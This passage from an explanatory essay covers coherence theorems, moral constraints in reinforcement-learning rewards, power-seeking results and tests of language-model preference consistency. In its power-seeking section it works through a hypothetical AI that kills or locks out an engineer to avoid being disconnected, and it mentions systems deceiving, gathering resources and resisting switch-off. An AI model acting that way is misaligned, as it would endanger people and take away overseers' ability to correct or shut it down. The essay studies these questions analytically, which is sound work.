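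The same critic imagined a school class that trades pretend shares with pretend money. The students don't care how much money they end up with, but they love making prices match their favourite numbers. Easy profits would then go untaken without violating any theorem. Another participant objected that students who traded for fun would run out of money, so those with consistent strategies would soon dominate the market. Competition can therefore push a group towards coherence even when most of its members don't want it. This pressure is strongest where traders who lose money have to stop trading, and it favours whatever helps them survive, so it would work against a constraint only to the extent that keeping the constraint was a disadvantage.

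### Is there a theorem?

Shah grants that the theorems show what coherence arguments need at step 1, but Elliott Thornley denies this in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). He disputes the claim that an agent is liable to choose a dominated strategy unless some utility function represents it as maximizing expected utility. A dominated strategy is worse than some available alternative in a way the agent cares about and better in none.

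Thornley goes through the theorems that writers on AI have cited. The representation theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey are not about dominated strategies. The Dutch book arguments show that someone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss, so they constrain beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem is about dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Thornley argues that Omohundro overlooks completeness and continuity in his derivation. Money-pump arguments like Gustafsson's could fill the gap, but they rest on assumptions about how agents choose and are not theorems.

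Thornley locates the weak point in completeness. An agent may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, and still have none if someone adds a dollar to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. If the agent were indifferent, it would prefer the egg once the dollar was added. Lazar's example of someone who can't compare a killing with the loss of a national park has the same structure.

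An agent with such a gap seems open to exploitation. It might swap the egg for the album, and then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar. Neither swap goes against its preferences, but together they lose it a dollar. Thornley answers that it can adopt a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Having given up the egg, it will not accept the egg minus a dollar. He then argues that the policy never forces the agent to act against its preferences:

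1. Suppose the agent turns down A and must later choose between B and C. The policy could force it to act against a preference only if, say, it ruled out B because B is worse than A, and C is worse than B.
2. If the agent's preferences are transitive, C is then also worse than A.
3. Everything the agent could get by turning down A would then be worse than A, and an agent that looked ahead would have kept A.

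This is a better defence than resolute choice, which required the agent with Kamm's circular preferences to act against one of them. But it relies on foresight, and critics pointed out that real agents rarely know which offers are coming. Thornley replies that a loss due to ignorance need not indicate a defect in the agent's preferences.

Other commenters complained that Thornley was refuting a claim nobody had made. Several of the writers he quotes say only that an agent will do worse "in some situations", which may never arise. A powerful system could violate the axioms over one trivial matter and otherwise behave as a maximizer. They also thought it odd to say there are no coherence theorems when von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is plainly related to coherence. Thornley replied that people can use the term as they like, but that he rejects the weaker claim too, because his policy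 protects the agent in every such situation. If we define "coherence theorem" loosely enough for some to exist, those theorems no longer support the prediction that advanced AI will maximize expected utility.

A better objection is that, seen from outside, an agent that has swapped the egg for the album and refused to swap back at a loss chooses as if it valued the two equally. After enough choices, its remembered refusals might make it behave as if it had a complete ranking, but that ranking would depend on the order of the offers. Thornley adds that, even if an agent pays to go from vanilla ice cream to strawberry, to chocolate and back to vanilla, we can't tell whether it has lost anything until we know whether it cares about flavours or about sequences of trades. So his objection and Shah's lead to the same missing premise. In "Will AI Avoid Exploitation?" (2023), the philosopher Adam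 Bales also concludes that the inference from avoiding exploitation to maximizing expected utility fails, though he thinks the way it fails is instructive about how to model advanced AI.

### Would a constrained system be safe?

The coherence argument may not rule out an AI system that keeps moral constraints, but William D'Alessandro argues in "Deontology and Safe Artificial Intelligence" (2024) that the constraints would not make it especially safe. Following a moral theory is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety, and he thinks we should choose safety when the two conflict.

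The scale from the bridge case permits a killing that saves more than a thousand lives, and a system that made decisions for millions of people might often believe that a killing would save that many. A constraint against killing also doesn't forbid a system to deceive people, gather resources or resist being switched off, as long as it kills no one. The developers would have to think of those acts in advance and give them penalties of their own.

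## What can still be predicted about an AI whose utility covers its own acts?

Developers who want an AI system to keep a constraint have to put it into a form the system can learn from, which in reinforcement learning is usually a numerical reward. Computer scientists have worked out which constraints a reward can express, and their results help show what we can predict about a system that cares about its own acts.

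### Rewarding states, acts and histories

The standard model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the acts available in each state, and the probabilities with which each act leads from one state to another. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and act, not on what happened earlier. The best policy, or rule for acting, is the one with the highest expected total reward. The total usually discounts later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 0.37 times as much as an immediate one.

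Designers can attach the reward to different things:

- *States.* The system might get 1 for each person alive. A killing by the system then counts like any other death, unless the state includes a record of who killed whom.
- *State-action pairs.* The system might lose 1000 whenever it kills someone. The constraint from the bridge case fits here. If the probability p of a sleeper is part of the state, wrecking the bridge earns 5 − 1000p.
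- *Whole histories.* Each complete sequence of states and acts gets its own number. Shah's construction, on which any behaviour maximizes some utility function, uses rewards of this kind.

A reward on state-action pairs represents the agent-relative ranking, but not the time-relative one. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of 1,000 for a killing today becomes 990 for a killing tomorrow, so the system would kill one person today to avoid killing two tomorrow. Discounting reduces the value of tomorrow's rescues in the same proportion, so the system ranks tomorrow's options the same way today as it will tomorrow.

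In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks a reward can express if it may depend on states and acts but not on history. A task could be a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies or an ordering of histories. They proved that each type includes tasks that no such reward can express. In one example with two states and two acts, the agent must choose a different act in each state, and it doesn't matter which act goes with which state.

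The same arithmetic rules out a simple norm of fairness. Suppose a program decides two equally good applications, one after the other, and must either approve both or reject both. Let a₁ and r₁ be the rewards for approving and rejecting the first, and a₂ and r₂ the rewards for the second. Then:

(a₁ + a₂) + (r₁ + r₂) = (a₁ + r₂) + (r₁ + a₂)

The two fair policies have the same combined reward as the two unfair ones, so they cannot both beat both of the unfair ones.

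Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three acts. In nearly every setting, some of the sets could not be expressed by any reward. They also gave efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward or establish that none exists. But even if a task can be expressed in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that expresses it in all of them, so a designer needs to know where the system will operate.

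Adding memory solves the fairness problem. If the state at the second application includes the first decision, the reward can penalize a mismatch. A reward machine adds this memory with a small automaton that changes state when certain events occur. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) explains that the automaton keeps enough memory to turn a history-dependent reward back into an ordinary one. In *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026), the reward depends on both the environment's state and the machine's. If the machine stored appointments, the reward could penalize golf only on days when the system had one. Designers choose what the machine stores, so they don't have to include the whole history.

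### What a weighted sum leaves out

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, asked when a single reward on state-action pairs could replace several separate rewards, such as one for lives saved and one for avoiding violations. They required the single reward to rank every policy correctly, because training seldom finds the best policy. They note that the question would be rather trivial if the reward only had to pick out the best policy, since any policy that picks one definite act in each state is optimal under some reward.

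They proved that one reward can replace several only if it is a weighted sum of them. "Add 1 for each life saved and subtract 1000 for each killing" is a weighted sum, so a constraint with a fixed price passes. Other ways of representing constraints do not:

| Constraint | Can a reward on state-action pairs express it? |
|---|---|
| Each killing costs 1000 | Yes |
| Minimize killings first, and use other goals only to break ties | No, apart from degenerate cases |
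| Pursue other goals, but keep the expected number of killings below a cap | No, apart from degenerate cases |
| Let each further life saved count for less than the one before | Not without a running total in the state |
| Never give up the ability to do something | Only separately for each environment |

In a small, known environment, a large enough penalty can still produce the same best policy as the tie-breaking rule, though the two will rank some other policies differently.

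The fourth row concerns the limit that Lazar and Lee-Stronach placed on the value of saving lives to represent an absolute constraint. Skalse and Abate show that if two reward functions put all histories in the same order, the total reward from one must be a straight-line function of the total from the other, at least for discount factors of 0.5 or more. The total reward therefore cannot follow a curve that flattens out as more people are saved. In a tree-shaped environment, where each state can occur after only one history, the total can follow any curve, but the designer needs detailed knowledge of the environment, and the same reward would not produce the same behaviour elsewhere.

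The last row concerns what Skalse and Abate call modal tasks, which depend on what the agent could do as well as what it does. Their example is an instruction to always be able to return to the starting state. Sen's norm against taking the largest piece of cake is similar. In any known environment, an ordinary reward can express the same task. But no single reward can do so in all environments, unless the task's dependence on what the agent could do makes no difference. For the instruction about returning, a designer could list every state from which return is possible and penalize the rest, but would have to make a new list for each new environment. The rule "always leave people able to switch you off" is also a modal task.

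### A cap on the probability of violation

Engineers often want to limit the probability of a violation instead of assigning it a penalty. Suppose the limit is 0.5 per cent and a system has two options. The safe one is worth 0 and carries no risk of a violation. The other is worth 5 before any penalty and has a 1 per cent chance of a violation.

If the system takes the risky option with probability q, the chance of a violation is 0.01q and the expected value is 5q. The cap limits q to one half, so the best policy is to take the risky option with probability one half, which gives an expected value of 2.5.

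If a fixed penalty of λ per violation replaces the cap, the risky option is worth 5 − 0.01λ. The system always takes the risk if λ is below 500 and never takes it if λ is above 500. At exactly 500, both options and every mixture of them are worth 0, so the system may toss the coin, but it may also take the risk every time.

No utility function over the two results could reproduce the cap's ranking, because the cap ranks the coin toss above both of the options it mixes, which the independence axiom rules out. If the coin selects the risky option, the system has to take a 1 per cent risk, which is twice the cap. It would refuse if it applied the cap afresh after the toss. To carry out the best policy, it must count the toss as part of what it has done, as Machina's mother does when she gives Abigail the treat.

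Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found the same problem in a task without violations. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible in a third. The best policy chooses at random between the two moves available in each region, and no fixed set of reward weights guarantees that an agent learns this policy.

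Their remedy is to let the penalty vary and to treat its current level as part of the state. The penalty rises when the agent falls short of a requirement and drops when the agent does better than required. In the capped example, it would climb past 500 while the system took the risk and fall while the system avoided it, so the system would end up taking the risk about half the time. They proved that, under some standard assumptions, such an agent meets its requirements in the long run with probability one and earns nearly the highest possible reward. The penalty has to keep changing, because if the designers freeze it at any point, the resulting policy may be far from the best one.

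The guarantee covers the long-run average, which is an odd thing for a moral constraint to protect. If the penalty responds to actual violations, one violation raises it by 0.995 of a step and each harmless choice lowers it by 0.005, so 199 harmless choices cancel one violation. A system with a clean record would therefore become more willing to take risks, and the next person it endangers could fairly object that its record doesn't justify putting her at greater risk.

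### Keeping the constraint outside the reward

Another approach leaves the reward unchanged and restricts the policies the system may consider. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use the reward only for the system's mission. They write the constraint as a formula in a logic of probabilities, such as "with probability at least 0.85, avoid the hazard until you reach the goal". Their algorithm starts with a policy that satisfies the formula and goes through the states one at a time. In each state it discards acts that would make the probability of compliance too low, then picks the remaining act with the highest expected reward. It stops when no single permitted change would raise the expected reward.

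This procedure always produces a policy that satisfies the formula, but the policy may be only locally best, meaning that changing several acts at once could improve it. In tests, the algorithm found the best policy in a four-state environment but got stuck on a worse one in a larger grid with a hazard. Letting it sometimes pick an allowed act at random helped, but on the harder of two constraints it still found the best policy in at most 42 of 100 runs.

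Makarova and Abbas consider only policies without randomization, so on the capped example their method returns the safe option:

| Method | How often the system takes the risk | Average value | Risk of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty below 500 | Always | 5 | 1% |
| Fixed penalty of 500 | Any frequency | 0 to 5 | 0 to 1% |
| Fixed penalty above 500 | Never | 0 | 0 |
| Varying penalty | About half the time | About 2.5 | About 0.5% |
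| Restriction to allowed policies, without randomization | Never | 0 | 0 |

The average values leave out the penalties. The last method gives up 2.5 in value, but it never lets a coin toss expose anyone to a risk above the cap.

Makarova and Abbas also ask whether their constraint could be a utility function. In the logic they use, an agent ought to do whatever the acts with the highest utility have in common, so every obligation should come from some utility. They suspect that for some formulas, the designer would have to assign this utility to whole histories, using the formula itself to decide which histories get high utility. They conclude that this seems to make the utility function unnecessary. Consequentializing by the Footian Procedure is circular in the same way.

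### Does such a system still seek power?

Many arguments about dangerous AI include the prediction that systems with very different goals will try to stay switched on and gain resources, because doing so helps with almost any goal. According to *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a version of this in 2021 for rewards on states. In certain environments, most reward functions make it optimal to stay alive and keep options open. In Pac-Man, surviving at least one more step is optimal for most reward functions. The 2022 paper extends the result to many other ways of making decisions, including any that depend only on the expected utility of outcomes.

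The tendency depends on what counts as an outcome. Suppose a system controls a lamp. At the start it chooses whether to disconnect its controls for good. If it stays connected, each of its next 20 commands turns the lamp red or green. If it disconnects, it can still issue the commands, but the lamp stays dark. We can count the outcomes on each side and suppose that every order of preference among them is equally likely:

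| What has utility | Outcomes if connected | Outcomes if disconnected | Share of rankings that favour staying connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lamp's final colour | 2 | 1 | Two thirds |
| The sequence of colours | 1,048,576 | 1 | All but about one in a million |
| The sequence of commands and colours | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | Half |

In the last row, we can pair each history on one side with a history on the other and swap their utilities. This turns every ranking that favours staying connected into one that favours disconnecting, and vice versa, so there are equally many of each and the general tendency to keep control disappears. The tendency would return if disconnecting also stopped the system from issuing commands, because that side would then have only one history.

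The even split does not make a constrained system safe. It comes from giving each sequence of commands a utility unrelated to that of any other, and the best policy for a typical utility function of this kind looks like random twitching. A constraint adds a penalty for one type of act to a utility that otherwise depends on results, and power is still useful for getting those results.

Suppose the system on the bridge gains 5 units of utility a month by saving five people and loses 1,000 for each person it kills. An engineer is about to disconnect it permanently, and it can stop her only by killing her. With a discount factor of 0.99 a month, its future rescues are worth 5/(1 − 0.99) = 500, so it lets her disconnect it. With a factor of 0.998, they are worth 2,500, so it kills her. If it could stop her by locking a door, it would do so under either factor. A rule that people must always be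 able to disconnect it would forbid locking the door, but that rule is a modal task, so Skalse and Abate's result applies to it.

We can therefore predict a good deal about a constrained system if we know its reward, its discount factor and which acts carry a penalty, but very little if we know only that its utility covers its own acts.

### Do language models have consistent preferences?

Large language models have no written utility function, so researchers try to infer one from the models' answers. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) assembled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed 18 open and 5 proprietary models two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and accepted only the answers "A" or "B". They repeated the questions with the options in both orders to estimate the probability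 of each choice.

They then fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome x varies from one answer to the next around a mean μ(x), with variance σ²(x):

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and the variances add to 1, the language model picks the outcome with the higher mean 84 per cent of the time. A good fit indicates that a single ranking, plus noise, explains the answers.

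Mazeika and colleagues found that larger language models had more definite and more consistent preferences. If a model chose at random between each pair of outcomes, a quarter of all triples would be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. For the largest models, the probability of a circular triple was below 1 per cent. They conclude that value systems emerge in language models as the models get larger. They treat this as separate from whether a model values a lottery at the expected utility of its outcomes, a question that matters for constraints under risk.

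*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats the procedure with seven newer models on four topics: religions, animals, countries and policies. Utilities fitted to some of the choices predicted the remaining ones with an average accuracy of 94.4 per cent and a minimum of 88.9 per cent. Shah's function for the twitching robot could not have predicted choices it was not fitted to.

Models do less well on a stricter test. If a model prefers A to B 70 per cent of the time and B to C 80 per cent of the time, a single ranking with the same noise for every outcome implies that it prefers A to C at least 80 per cent of the time. If it does so only 60 per cent of the time, its preferences do not form a circle, but they do not fit such a ranking either. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports statistically significant violations of this condition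 for every combination of model and dataset it covers. One of the datasets is Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. As the title indicates, several rankings together predict the answers better than one.

This does not refute the model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, because their model lets the noise differ between outcomes. Suppose A, B and C have mean utilities of 1, 0 and −0.5, with a variance of 0.125 for A and B and 8 for C. The model then predicts that A is chosen over B 98 per cent of the time, B over C 57 per cent and A over C only 70 per cent. So the violations could come from several rankings or from one ranking with uneven noise.

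Other work looks at what affects a model's choices besides the outcomes. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) treats the scores that a model gives to its possible one-word answers as utilities. It finds that the models are coherent about economic content, but that economically irrelevant features of the prompt also change their choices. For repeated games, *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes how an agent values outcomes from how it values acts. The value of an act also depends on how far ahead the agent plans and what it expects from its partner, so we can infer the agent's preferences from its choices only if we assume something about both.

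These tests can fail because the experimenters decide in advance what counts as an outcome. They treat the pet parrot as the same outcome whatever the other option is. If it could count as a different outcome for each alternative, as Maurice's staying at home does, no answers could form a circle.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tests whether a model's choices fit a single ranking of seven moral principles. For each of the 21 pairs, the model judges which principle would be worse to violate. If we record only which principle the model chooses more often in each pair, about 2.1 million patterns of answers are possible, and only 5,040 of them (about 0.24 per cent) fit a single ranking. A stricter version of the test requires the model to follow the ranking at least 90 per cent of the time for each pair.

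An experimenter could test for a constraint in the same way, by asking a model to choose between "five people are murdered" and "you kill one person to prevent five murders", then repeating the question with another system as the killer. Different answers would be evidence of an agent-relative ranking, and replacing the certain killing with lotteries would show how much risk the model accepts. But the answers would not show how it behaves when it has something to lose by keeping the constraint. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* is named for this kind of gap between the utilities researchers fit to a model's answers and what the model does.
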